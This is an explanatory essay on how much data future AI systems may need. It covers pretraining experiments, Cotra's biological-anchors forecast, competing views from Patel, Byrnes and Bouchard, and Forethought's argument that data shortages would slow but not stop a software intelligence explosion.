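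Rewriting documents seems to help in a way that ensembles don't. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that rephrased documents lowered the estimated best loss of an ensemble by at least 0.12. Text from self-distillation, in which a model learns from the output of another model of its own size, gave no extra benefit. Self-distillation may mostly have the same effect as averaging several models, while a rephrased document presents the same facts in different words.

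### Training on patterns without meaning

Some researchers have tried training material with no human content. Lee, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, used cellular automata, which are grids of cells that change step by step. A fixed rule determines each cell's next state from its neighbours' current states. For every training sequence, the researchers chose a new rule at random, in the form of a tiny neural network, and ran it on a 12-by-12 grid. The language model had to predict how the grid would develop, which it could do only by working out the rule from the earlier steps. The researchers hoped this would teach the model a general habit of finding patterns, which it could then apply to language.

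The models were trained on 164 million tokens of these patterns before their ordinary training. The largest had three billion parameters and was trained on 98 billion tokens of text. In most tests, the models ended with up to 6% lower perplexity than models trained without the patterns. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so a 6% reduction means the loss was about 0.06 lower. They also needed 1.3 to 1.6 times fewer tokens to match a model trained without the patterns. The patterns worked better than ten times as many tokens of extra web text, and they added very little computation.

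A retest in October 2026 was much less favourable. In *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026) repeated one of the original experiments and got a 5.4% improvement from training on patterns. They then greatly reduced the size of the random numbers that represent each token at the start of training. This alone improved the ordinary model by 9.0%. With the same change, the model that had trained on patterns was no better than the ordinary one.

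They then tested whether patterns help when the computation for them is added to ordinary training. Patterns helped when the model had only 50 or 100 million tokens of text, but the benefit had disappeared by a billion. They also tested whether patterns should take up part of a fixed computing budget. Patterns never beat using the whole budget on text in these tests. Even when only 100 million tokens of text were available, training on them again worked better than using any of the synthetic material, which also included nested brackets and made-up reference tasks. The largest test used 881 million parameters and 50 billion tokens.

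Forgetting may be part of the problem. The models began to lose their ability to predict the patterns as soon as they moved on to text. Mixing a few patterns into every batch prevented this but did not significantly improve their performance on language. Stern and colleagues didn't repeat the three-billion-parameter experiment, so larger models might still benefit. But the gain disappeared with a better starting point, so it gives little reason to expect large savings.

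### Better learners or better supplied?

Small experiments show that a language model can learn more from the same text, but Patel doubts that the leading models have become more sample-efficient. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that open models catch up quickly by copying closed models' answers, without knowing their training methods.

The distillation experiment by Kim and colleagues shows a weakness in this argument. Their ensemble had the same 200 million tokens as the models it beat, so its whole advantage came from how they trained and combined its members. A single small model trained on the ensemble's output still got 83% of that advantage. A competitor that trains on a closed model's answers could likewise get the benefit of a better training method without learning the method. We would therefore expect competitors to catch up quickly whether the lead came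 from data or from methods.

A direct test of progress in sample efficiency would give methods from different years the same data and compare the results. On the Atari benchmark, which does this, the best median score rose from 0.14 in 2019 to 1.29 in 2024, a clear improvement, at least in simple video games. For language, the BabyLM and Slowrun contests hold the text fixed and have also produced large gains. But they use a tiny fraction of the text that a leading model is trained on, and many of their methods need too much computation per token to suit a trillion-token run. Published figures for large models, such as Kimi K3's, usually combine the effects of changes in design, training and data.

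Leading developers already substitute computation for data on a large scale through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Patel describes this as a way of generating synthetic data, since the model learns from its own successful attempts.

Some people hope for far larger savings. The companies Flapping Airplanes and Core Automation aim to make models that learn from much less data, and Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, has set a target of a thousandfold improvement. By comparison, the largest saving in the Slowrun experiments was about thirteenfold, on 100 million tokens. A thousandfold saving would cut DeepSeek-V4-Pro's 33 trillion training tokens to 33 billion, still about 120 times as much language as a person receives by the age of 18.

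## What have forecasters said future systems will need?

Forecasters disagree about whether savings on that scale will come, and about whether AI needs them to change the world. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy, made the most explicit forecast. *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that affects the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. To make that estimate, Cotra had to estimate how much data such a system would need, and she started from the human brain.

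### From the brain to a data requirement

Cotra put the brain's speed at about 10¹⁵ operations a second and assumed that a transformative model would need about ten times that. Neural networks perform a fairly steady number of operations per parameter, so she could turn the speed into a size of about 300 trillion parameters. Her formula was

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

- F is the number of operations per "subjective second", the time a model takes to process what a person would take in during one second. For a language model, that is three or four words.
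- P is the number of parameters.
- K × P^α is the number of training samples. In her worked example, K is 1,700 and α is 0.8.
- H is the horizon length, or how many subjective seconds each sample lasts.

If the number of samples a model needs grows with its size raised to the power of 0.8, a model twice as large needs 1.74 times as many samples. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra traces this exponent largely to the 2020 scaling experiments by Kaplan and colleagues.

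Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* (2022) defines horizon length roughly as the amount of data it takes to tell whether a small change has made a model better or worse. When a model is learning to predict text, feedback comes with the next word, after about a second, but when it is learning to run a company, it might take years to tell whether a decision was good.

Here are a short and a long horizon with Cotra's central values:

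samples: 1,700 × (3 × 10¹⁴)^0.8 ≈ 6.5 × 10¹⁴

horizon of 32 seconds: 10¹⁶ × 32 × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³² operations

horizon of one year: 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2 × 10³⁸ operations

The model and the number of samples are the same in both cases, but the longer wait for feedback multiplies the compute by a million. The short case amounts to about 660 million years of experience and the long one to 650 trillion. Nobody could collect that much experience in the real world, so Cotra assumed that a long-horizon model would have to run much faster than real time, mostly in simulation and with very little human involvement.

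Cotra used wide ranges for all these quantities, so her published medians differ somewhat from these sums. She also considered three other ways of using biology as a guide. The weights in the table come from Epoch AI's summary.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median training compute (operations) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Training resembles a brain's first 32 years | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 17 minutes | 10³¹ | 15% |
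| Genome | As many parameters as the genome has bytes, feedback after a year or more | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback within 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁸ | 20% |
| Evolution | Training repeats all the computation in nervous systems since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that all six estimates were too low. For comparison, pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 10²⁵ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per token for each parameter in use. Cotra then projected how fast computing would get cheaper, algorithms would improve and companies would raise their spending, and estimated a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2050.

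### Why a sample might last a year

Cotra thought that a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar jobs about as efficiently as a person does. Decades of work on hand-written learning rules had not produced anything close to that efficiency. She therefore expected researchers to train a model to be a good learner, an approach called meta-learning, in which every sample is an attempt to learn a whole new skill. Researchers can tell whether a change has made the model a better learner only after it has spent time trying to learn something. Evolution involved a similar delay, since it took about a generation to test each change to the brain.

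Her smaller example is a model that can learn any new video game as quickly as a person. She assumed a horizon of one hour and a network of three billion parameters, which is between a bee's brain and a mouse's in size. The formula gives about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, which she priced at $200 million in 2020. Pretraining DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about half as many operations, so a large company could now afford the experiment.

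Cotra also listed ways to shorten the horizon. People can reward a promising step long before its benefits arrive, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. A system can chain many short steps of reasoning together and then learn to produce the conclusion directly, much as AlphaZero's network learns from its search. Some long-range lessons may also be very simple. Suppose a simulated body has to learn to walk, which gives feedback at every step, and also has to discover that walking left for 10,000 steps earns a reward. If only one sample in a thousand is about the direction, the average horizon is

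(999 × 1 + 1 × 10,000) ÷ 1,000 ≈ 11 steps

A real job mixes skills that take different lengths of time, and the average depends heavily on the mixture. Cotra modeled ten levels of skill, the shortest lasting a second and each of the others ten times as long as the one before. If 80% of practice goes to the shortest skills, 80% of the remainder to the next level, and so on, the average horizon is 15 minutes. If each level instead gets 20% of the remaining practice, the average is 4.4 years. She was "very uncertain" which was closer to the truth.

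A 2023 experiment tested part of this in reinforcement learning. *The effect of horizon length on scaling laws* reports that the required compute still followed a power law in model size, with an exponent similar to the one for language models, but the multiplier varied a lot between environments. This supports the form of Cotra's equation, but it also means that the multiplier for a real job is hard to guess without training a model on it.

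### What the forecast got wrong

Cotra's date now looks too late, and horizon length isn't the main reason. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) uses a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the assumptions with what happened. Cotra had expected better algorithms to make training about 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%. Together with growth in spending and hardware, this made "effective compute" rise about 10.7-fold a year, while she had expected 3.6-fold. At those rates, a millionfold increase takes

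expected: log(10⁶) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 10.8 years

actual: log(10⁶) ÷ log(10.7) ≈ 5.8 years

At the recent pace, going from a 32-second horizon to a one-year horizon would take only about six years, if that pace can last. When Crox put the measured rates into a 2023 update of Cotra's model, the forecast moved to 2030. But effective compute measures how much less computation a given result takes, and it can rise even if the amount of human data doesn't fall.

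Cotra based her rate mainly on an image-recognition task where most of the easy gains had already been made, and then lowered the figure. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. The blogger Nostalgebraist complained at the time that she had spent her effort on the wrong things.

Yudkowsky distrusted the comparison with biology altogether and expected a new approach to arrive first and make the calculations irrelevant. Astral Codex Ten says this has not happened so far, but credits him with arguing that AI would probably come before 2050 whether or not the existing approach produced it.

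The estimated data exponent also changed after the Chinchilla experiments, when the better estimate was that data should grow in proportion to model size. At 20 samples per parameter, Cotra's 300-trillion-parameter model would need 6 × 10¹⁵ samples, about nine times as many as before. Chinchilla also showed that a smaller model with more data can beat a larger one, and a framework that fixes the model's size in advance rules out that trade-off, so the higher data requirement may make transformative AI seem harder to build than it is. A commenter on *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* adds that an animal can't easily double the data it gets in its lifetime, so animals may have evolved bigger brains than a machine with plenty of data would need.

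Another commenter worried that there wouldn't be enough text. This commenter read Cotra's full ranges as having a median of 22 trillion samples, while an estimate at the time put the public text available for training at 3.2 trillion tokens. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has since trained on 33 trillion tokens. The supply has therefore been less of an obstacle for short horizons than it seemed in 2022, but for long horizons, nobody has trillions of records of year-long projects.

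### From seconds of practice to a day's work

In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, and raised her probability of it arriving by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Her most important reason was that she now thought a model would only need to automate most of AI research, because the resulting systems could then work out the rest. She had previously pictured a model that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. AI research also seemed easier to learn from practice on short tasks, since there is a lot of code to train on and a program can often test the result quickly. She therefore gave more weight to the possibility that a simple scaled-up language model, with a horizon of about one second, would be enough.

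Cotra did not accept EfficientZero's two hours of Atari, which some people cited, as evidence that machines had become efficient learners. *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* argues that EfficientZero spent those hours learning facts such as which way the paddle moves, which a person picks up in perhaps 15 to 60 seconds, and then relied on search to play well. Cotra said she would be more impressed by a model that had practised on many games and then learned an unseen one decently within a few hours, or by one that gained good language skills from only as many words as a person encounters in a lifetime. The small BabyLM models have since met the second test for grammar, but not for knowledge of the world.

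Meanwhile, models can now do much longer tasks. METR, an evaluation group that Cotra later joined, rates software tasks by how long they take a human expert. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that, of the 19 tasks that take people more than eight hours, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. METR estimated that the model had an even chance of completing a 12-hour task, with a margin of error from 5 to 66 hours. In January, Cotra had predicted that the task length at which models have an even chance of success would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Within weeks she raised her prediction to over 100 hours.

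METR calls this measure a "time horizon", which is easy to confuse with Cotra's horizon length. METR's term refers to the length of the jobs a finished model can do, while Cotra's refers to how long a model waits for feedback during training. These models learned mostly from predicting text, where feedback comes at every token, and from practice on tasks that a program could check. If they can now do a day's work, then much of what they learned from quick feedback must carry over to longer jobs. Cotra listed this possibility in 2020, and it is evidence against the view that a model needs day-long samples to learn day-long work. The evidence would be stronger if companies published how long their practice tasks run, because some may last for hours.

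Astral Codex Ten, by contrast, considers the "seconds" anchor refuted, because models can already do tasks that take people seconds and are still not AGI. That seems to confuse the two horizons. The short-horizon anchor concerns a brain-sized network trained with 10³¹ operations, about a million times as many as DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining used, and nobody has built such a network.

Cotra points out that most software projects lasting many months may be "a bunch of few-week tasks in a trenchcoat", just as a hundred-question arithmetic test is really a hundred tasks of thirty seconds each. If so, systems that can reliably do two weeks' work could take on projects of any size, with some managing the others. She doubts that this will fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task.

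AI's success at a task seems to depend at least as much on how easy the work is to check as on how long it would take a person. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) predicts that by the end of 2026 AI will have a 50% chance of completing software tasks that would take a person years or decades, provided they are easy to check and need few new ideas. At 90% reliability, it predicts that AI will complete only tasks that would take a person hours or days.

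None of this settles Cotra's original worry about learning, because a day of programming mostly calls on skills the model already has, whereas a new employee also learns new ones. Cotra's revised forecast leaves that problem for AI systems that do AI research to solve. Some later forecasts have dropped the comparison with brains. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) describes a model that uses METR's measurements to estimate the effective compute needed for an "Automated Coder", an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

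### Skills added one at a time

Dwarkesh Patel expects that each new skill will still require many expert examples under present methods. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he compares a language model to a person who must read every public program on GitHub before becoming a competent programmer. Educating a person that way would be absurd, but companies can afford to train models that way for common tasks.

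Patel says the laboratories plan to handle jobs that keep producing unfamiliar problems by first automating AI research, then having the automated researchers discover a more efficient way to learn. He leaves open whether systems that learn so inefficiently can make that discovery. He is impatient with people who think AI can't speed up its own development and with those who assume that "God pops out the other end".

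If a model learned an unfamiliar profession from its manuals and a few weeks on the job, and still had the skill a year later, that would be strong evidence against Patel's view. A widening gap between closed and open models would also count against it, since he relies on the gap being short now. His bet on rising demand for software engineers in 2028 is a weaker test. He expects demand to rise largely because AI makes engineers more valuable, and that could happen no matter how much data the AI needed.

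### A missing algorithm

Steven Byrnes thinks that more data and more chips will never turn language models into AGI. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that someone will find a different kind of algorithm, closer to the brain's, and that one gaming graphics card will be enough to train it from scratch to human level.

Byrnes's main evidence is the human cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. He regards it as a single learning algorithm, repeated with small variations across about 100 million similar units, that starts out with random connections. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome and have hardly changed since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Yet people with this one design invented farming, computers and rockets. A person can work out how to operate a new kind of robot within a few hours, without anyone starting a research project or breeding a new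 type of human. Byrnes expects future AI to do the same, so the task-by-task training that Patel describes would disappear.

Byrnes says the new algorithm would need a thousandth of the compute that went into language models in 2022. Google's PaLM, from that year, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. On a graphics card that does 10¹⁴ operations a second, a thousandth of that would take

2.5 × 10²¹ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 25 million seconds, or about nine and a half months

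Byrnes's two figures are therefore consistent with each other. They are also about four billion times lower than Cotra's short-horizon estimate, partly because the two differ on how much computation the brain does. Cotra estimates that a brain performs 10²⁴ operations in 32 years, which is 400 times what Byrnes allows for all of training. Byrnes bases his lower figure on his own views about what the brain computes, which are hard for an outsider to check.

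Byrnes argues that such a powerful algorithm could exist without anyone having found it yet, because even very valuable discoveries can take a very long time. He admits that very profitable ideas rarely stay undiscovered for long, but mentions wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as exceptions. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics that was still unsolved when he wrote, despite a million-dollar prize. He expects language models to be no more than helpful tools in the search for the new algorithm.

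Byrnes also expects only 0 to 30 person-years of research between the first impressive version and superintelligence. A commenter on *Foom & Doom 1* replies that language models also have a simple core, which a 30-page guide could explain, yet they took many years to develop. Researchers might also combine the new algorithm with language models, which would make the change more gradual. I think the brain's existence is good evidence that a far more efficient learner is possible, but much weaker evidence about how quickly people would perfect one.

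Byrnes guesses that AGI is 5 to 25 years away. His test for language models is whether one can write a business plan, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars of annual revenue with no human help. If a scaled-up language model did that, his main point would be wrong.

Yarrow Bouchard agrees that something basic is missing but thinks this means AGI is a long way off. In *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling*, Bouchard (2025) argues that general intelligence is the ability to learn quickly and efficiently, and that a large collection of slowly learned skills doesn't amount to it. Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000.

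*Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* (2025), also by Bouchard, lists six obstacles: hierarchical planning (breaking a goal into smaller goals), continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. It claims that language models have made no progress on any of them. That claim is too strong for data efficiency, at least on a small scale, since the Slowrun contestants got nearly 13 times as much out of the same text. It fits continual learning better, since a language model can still lose what it learned during a session when the session ends.

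Bouchard's extreme confidence is harder to defend than the list. If the time needed to solve such problems is difficult to predict, as Bouchard writes, the chance of a breakthrough within seven years should be higher than 0.1%. Bouchard and Byrnes also disagree less about dates than it seems, because most of Byrnes's range falls after 2032. A model that kept learning new skills on the job from a few examples, and used them reliably in unfamiliar situations, would be evidence against Bouchard's view that scaling leads nowhere.

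### Known methods at a higher price

The 2026 LessWrong essay that called sample efficiency "poorly defined" without priors falls between these two views. Its author thinks most of the gap between people and machines comes from unfair comparisons, such as comparing an adult with a network that starts from nothing. Closing the rest of the gap, in this view, mainly requires methods that already exist in some form: world models, replay of old experience, synthetic data, larger networks, better reward functions and a way to keep learning after release. Silver and Sutton's hopes for learning from experience are broadly similar.

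Most of these methods save data by using more computation on each example. The author therefore expects training an AGI to take at least a thousand times more compute than Byrnes's graphics card could supply, though the finished model might run on a card like that. In a reply to Byrnes, the author gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current car computer. Two years of nonstop driving would be 17,500 hours, compared with the roughly 333 million hours Tesla's customers have driven.

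The essay's examples of saving data without using more compute look weaker than they did. Its strongest example of saving both was training on cellular automata, but Stern and colleagues later found that the benefit disappeared once they gave the ordinary model a better starting point. The evidence for methods that use a lot of compute has held up better, which fits the author's expectation that further data savings will take more compute. But the forecast depends on something like a world model broad enough for a language model to practise ordinary office work inside it, and nobody has shown one yet. If larger world models kept failing outside games and driving, Byrnes and Bouchard would have the better explanation.

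The author also argues that the gap matters less for jobs than people assume. Even if machines always needed a hundred times as much data as people, a company could train one model and run as many copies as it liked. People would keep jobs where collecting the data and training a model cost more than their wages, or where conditions change faster than anyone can retrain the model.

| Forecaster | Data needed | Compute needed | What must be invented | What to watch |
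|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | Trillions of samples, each lasting seconds to years | 10³¹ to 10³⁸ operations for a brain-sized network | Perhaps a way to train models to be good learners | Whether short practice carries over to long work |
| Cotra, since 2022 | Mostly text, code and short tasks | Near the low end of her earlier range | Little at first; AI researchers could find the rest | How much AI research AI can do alone |
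| Patel | Many expert examples for every skill | A great deal, for repeated practice on each task | A much more efficient way to learn | How much expert data each new skill takes |
| Byrnes | Roughly a person's experience | About one consumer graphics card | A brain-like learning algorithm | Whether a language model can build a large company alone |
| Bouchard | Far less than today's models use | More compute won't solve the problem | Solutions to six basic research problems | Whether models keep learning reliably on the job |
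| LessWrong essay, 2026 | Less real data, with more practice on each piece | At least a thousand times what Byrnes expects | Ways to make known methods work outside narrow settings | World models that work beyond games and driving |

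## Would a need for data slow a rapid rise in AI abilities?

Several of these forecasts rely on AI systems to solve the problem of learning efficiently. If AI could do AI research, it could improve the software behind its successors, which could then improve it further. Researchers call this feedback loop a software intelligence explosion if it keeps speeding up with a roughly fixed stock of chips. The "foom" that Hanson and Yudkowsky debated was a more extreme version. Forethought argued in September 2026 that a shortage of data would slow such an explosion but not stop it, and that AI would then quickly learn most jobs.

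### What makes the loop speed up

The loop accelerates only if each improvement makes the next one come sooner. Forethought's models summarise this in a number called r. In a simple version, r is how many times the efficiency of AI software doubles whenever the total research done so far doubles, and research goes as fast as the software allows. Each doubling of research then takes

2^(1 − r)

times as long as the one before. If r is 1.5, each doubling takes 0.71 times as long as the last, so progress accelerates. If r is 0.75, each takes 1.19 times as long, and the loop loses speed.

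Forethought counts the explosion as starting when a company's AIs, working without people, would make as much research progress as its human researchers would without modern AI. Together, the AIs and people might do ten times as much research work as the people alone, because each would do what they do best. But progress also depends on experiments, which need chips. Forethought accounts for this by raising research work to the power of about one half, so software would improve about three times as fast (10^0.5). AI progress as a whole would be about twice as fast.

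A shortage of data that lengthens every step by the same factor wouldn't change r. Suppose AI would otherwise take four months to get from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. If every step takes 50% longer, those times become six months and a month and a half, so progress is slower but still accelerates. But if the handicap grew from step to step, the acceleration could disappear. If the second step took six times as long as it otherwise would, it would last six months, as long as the first.

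### Three kinds of shortage

Forethought distinguishes between the quantity, quality and coverage of data. Take a company that is training a model to do accounts. More ledgers like the ones it already has would add quantity, and ledgers from better accountants would add quality. If it has only finished accounts, recordings of an accountant tracking down a missing invoice would add coverage. The effect of each shortage depends on how far AI has come:

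| Period | Quantity | Quality | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automating AI research | Already limits the gains from larger pretraining runs | Already limits them too | Could cause long delays, since few records show how researchers decide what to try |
| Software intelligence explosion | Little effect | Harder to improve beyond the best human work | New methods make human writing less useful |
| Spread through the economy | A few examples per job are enough | Ordinary, messy records will do | Missing for most jobs at first, but quick to collect |

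As the top row shows, Forethought concedes that a lack of data might significantly delay the automation of AI research, especially if practice on one research task helps little with others. Its claim that data won't stop the acceleration applies only once an explosion has begun.

### How much AI research AI can do

OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an automated "research intern", its term for a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, its agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work in its research organisation. People still set the priorities, and over half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

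OpenAI published new estimates in November for tasks that agents completed without help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

| Task | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| Work that would take a person 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Work that would take a person 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | not given | 79% (August to October) |
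| Writing the code that runs finished models | not given | 25% (August to October) |

OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate, so the rise doesn't cleanly measure how much the agents improved. If researchers now delegate harder work, the rise understates the improvement. The supply of public text also doesn't fully explain the differences between tasks. The web has far more code than records of people watching training runs, yet the agents did much better at watching runs.

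Deciding what to investigate, and making progress on it, seems harder for AI than engineering. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave leading agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computation. The agents did all the engineering by themselves but made no substantial progress on the questions, according to the people who wrote the papers. Two papers is a very small sample, and models have improved since the summer. Owen (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, also reports a "No" from early results on a test called InnovationEval. OpenAI's hundreds of mathematics papers show that AI can do original research when a proof settles the question, but a new training method has to be tested in experiments.

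*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an essay about the two-paper study, explains why the remaining human work matters so much. By a rule called Amdahl's law,

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work left to people + share AI does ÷ AI's speed-up)

If AI does half the work a hundred times as fast, the whole job goes only about twice as fast. If it does 90% of the work at that speed, the job goes about nine times as fast.

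Outsiders find all this hard to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the relevant abilities are also getting harder to measure. METR reports in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

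### When human material runs out

Disclosed training sets have grown about a hundredfold since GPT-3. They couldn't keep growing at that rate during a rapid rise in AI abilities, because on fixed hardware, training on ten times as much text would mean using a model a tenth of the size. Forethought replies that the rise doesn't depend on such growth. It forecasts by extending the trend in software progress, which means getting the same ability from less computation and less data. Researchers can also use the same dataset in every experiment.

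This deals with the quantity of data, but Forethought admits that much of the measured progress in software may really come from better data, as Patel believes. If so, the trend behind the forecast partly reflects the work of human experts and might not continue without them.

Companies have improved their data by filtering out poor text and paying specialists. OpenAI reportedly paid over 100 former investment bankers about $150 an hour to build financial models as examples. But once AI matches the best experts, companies can't hire anyone better, so AI has to create better material itself. AlphaZero did this by learning from its own searches, and a language model could also spend a long time on a problem and train on its best answer. People can also set problems they can't solve themselves, as long as they can check the answers.

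All of this uses chips, which are scarce during a rapid rise in AI abilities. AlphaZero could also use the rules of chess to determine who had won, but to find out whether a change to a language model helps, researchers have to train a model with it. A change that works in a small model may also fail in a large one. Forethought expects a one-time slowdown when data reaches the level of the best human work, but says the effect may be small, because data in many fields is already close to that level and progress in those fields may not have slowed.

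The remaining bottleneck is learning to use new techniques. Today's models learned about the transformer from millions of tutorials, discussions and programs that use it, and the original paper was a tiny part of their training data. If AI invents a replacement, there will be no such material to learn from. AI might then be as good as people at using existing methods but worse than them at using the ones it invents. Forethought calls the extra work of catching up a "paradigm tax".

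AI could write the missing literature on a new technique itself, but this takes computation, and AI often learns less from synthetic text than from human text, as Yang and colleagues found. People also have to learn each new technique from scratch, but AI would have the big advantage that thousands of copies could practise it at once. Forethought assumes that every later technique would arrive with the same lack of literature, so the handicap would stay constant. That is plausible if AI learns to write good teaching material, but less so if each new technique is further removed from the human writing that AI still relies on.

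A commenter on Forethought's essay thinks that an accelerating explosion may need roughly human sample efficiency before it can begin. Good researchers develop a sense of which ideas are worth trying, and in a fast-moving field they must keep updating it from only a few results. Forethought's essay partly anticipates this objection and expects AI to make up for weak judgment with constant testing and long reasoning, which would be a "major drag" but not a fatal one. Whether that works depends on how many experiments the available chips can run.

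### From chess to Go, and from code to nursing

Forethought expects that by the end of an intelligence explosion, AI will learn at least as efficiently as people, so it wouldn't need millions of examples for every job. This efficiency could come from new training methods, better in-context learning, synthetic data or something completely new. AI researchers would develop it mostly on digital tasks, where feedback is quick. Forethought argues that the same learning ability would also work on a hospital ward, pointing out that the AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, even though a network trained on chess can't play Go.

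AlphaZero is only narrow evidence that AI systems can learn skills quickly without human data. Chess and Go suit self-play unusually well because a program can simulate them perfectly and every game ends with a clear result. Nursing has neither a perfect simulator nor a final score, and DeepMind needed human games even for StarCraft.

A learning algorithm can also work in a new field without being efficient there. AlphaZero, for example, played 21 million games to learn Go. Forethought's argument requires an algorithm that still needs only a few examples when the subject changes. This efficiency comes partly from assumptions that happen to suit the task. An algorithm developed on software might rely on being able to undo a mistake and try again, which is often impossible in nursing.

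Forethought's other examples are broader. The transformer began with text and now also handles images, sound and robot control, though it has usually needed a lot of data in each field. People learn string theory with brains that evolved for hunting on the savanna. But people spend years handling objects before they learn algebra, whereas AI would have to go from symbols to the physical world.

The better argument is that developers could run tests instead of trusting these analogies. They could develop an algorithm on mathematics and coding, see whether it can also learn *World of Warcraft*, specialised accounting software or an old government computer system, and revise it if it failed. Human evolution included no such tests of later skills like algebra. But physical tests are slower. If a digital test takes an hour and a robot test takes a week, a team that revises its algorithm after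 every result gets 8,760 digital tries a year but 52 with a robot.

### A thousand recorded workers

An efficient learner would still need examples of each job. Forethought suggests having 1,000 people in each job record their screens and wear head cameras for four months:

1,000 people × 4 months = 4,000 months ≈ 333 years

The recordings contain about 600,000 hours of work, or about 330 years at 1,800 working hours a year. If a person takes three years to learn the job, that is about 110 times as much experience as one trainee gets, so the AI could learn the job even if it needed far more experience than a person. An AI that needed a thousand times as much experience as a person would need 3,000 years of it, which 9,000 people could provide in four months.

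Many occupations have that many workers, but some don't. If only 30 people know how to maintain an old railway signalling system, recording them all for four months would give only ten years of experience. Forethought expects AI to learn such jobs more slowly, by shadowing the person who does them.

The calculation assumes that watching a job teaches nearly as much as doing it. A trainee sees the results of their own mistakes, while a recording shows only what someone else did. Head cameras also don't capture what a worker feels or thinks. And four months of video can't show long-term results, such as whether a repair lasted ten years, however many people are recorded.

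The plan also depends on AI systems first getting better at learning. Robots still can't do open-ended work after the millions of hours of demonstrations mentioned in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, and this plan would give them only 600,000 hours per job. Tom Reed's point about studies that nobody has done also applies, since even a perfect learner would have to wait for someone to do them.

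Companies might also refuse to share their records, since an AI trained on them could help competitors. Forethought imagines a sandwich industry in which a bread company, a butter company and a cheese company each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their data to an AI company, the industry earns $9. If only two sell, the industry earns $5, but the third company controls something scarce and takes $4 of that. Since an equal share of the $9 is $3, every company has a reason to refuse to sell, and the deal may never happen.

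Forethought proposes training a separate AI on each company's records, for that company's use only. This protects each company's secrets, but the AIs learn more slowly because companies don't pool their data. Legal problems and resistance from employees could cause further delays. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most of the work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. That would require both the efficient algorithm and the cooperation of many companies.

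### Paying once for a slow learner

AI could also change the economy without learning efficiently, because every copy of a model can use what it learned in one training run. Suppose it costs $10,000 to teach a person a skill they use 20,000 times in their career, or 50 cents per use. Suppose teaching a model the same skill costs $100 million, ten thousand times as much. If the model uses the skill in a billion sessions, the training costs 10 cents per session, plus the cost of running the model. For a rare skill that customers need only 5,000 times, the training costs $20,000 per use.

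Patel makes an exception for work that keeps producing new problems. Four months of recordings may cover most of what an insurance clerk sees in a year, but an engineer diagnosing an unfamiliar fault has to learn about it on the spot.

In an earlier essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) argued that laboratories would have little reason to train models in advance to use web browsers and Excel if AI that learns like a person were close. This training is only weak evidence that such AI is not close, since a company can sell those skills now while it looks for something better, and it may hope that the trained models will help with the search.

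People also disagree about how much of the problem better tools can solve. Patel has described writing an essay with a language model. Its suggestions became good only after he had rewritten several paragraphs, and it lost what it had learned about his style when the session ended. *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning* calls this a "Skill Issue" and says he could have put far more work into his tools. Saved notes and samples can preserve much of what a model has learned about someone's style, but they work less well for knowledge that people can't easily write down.

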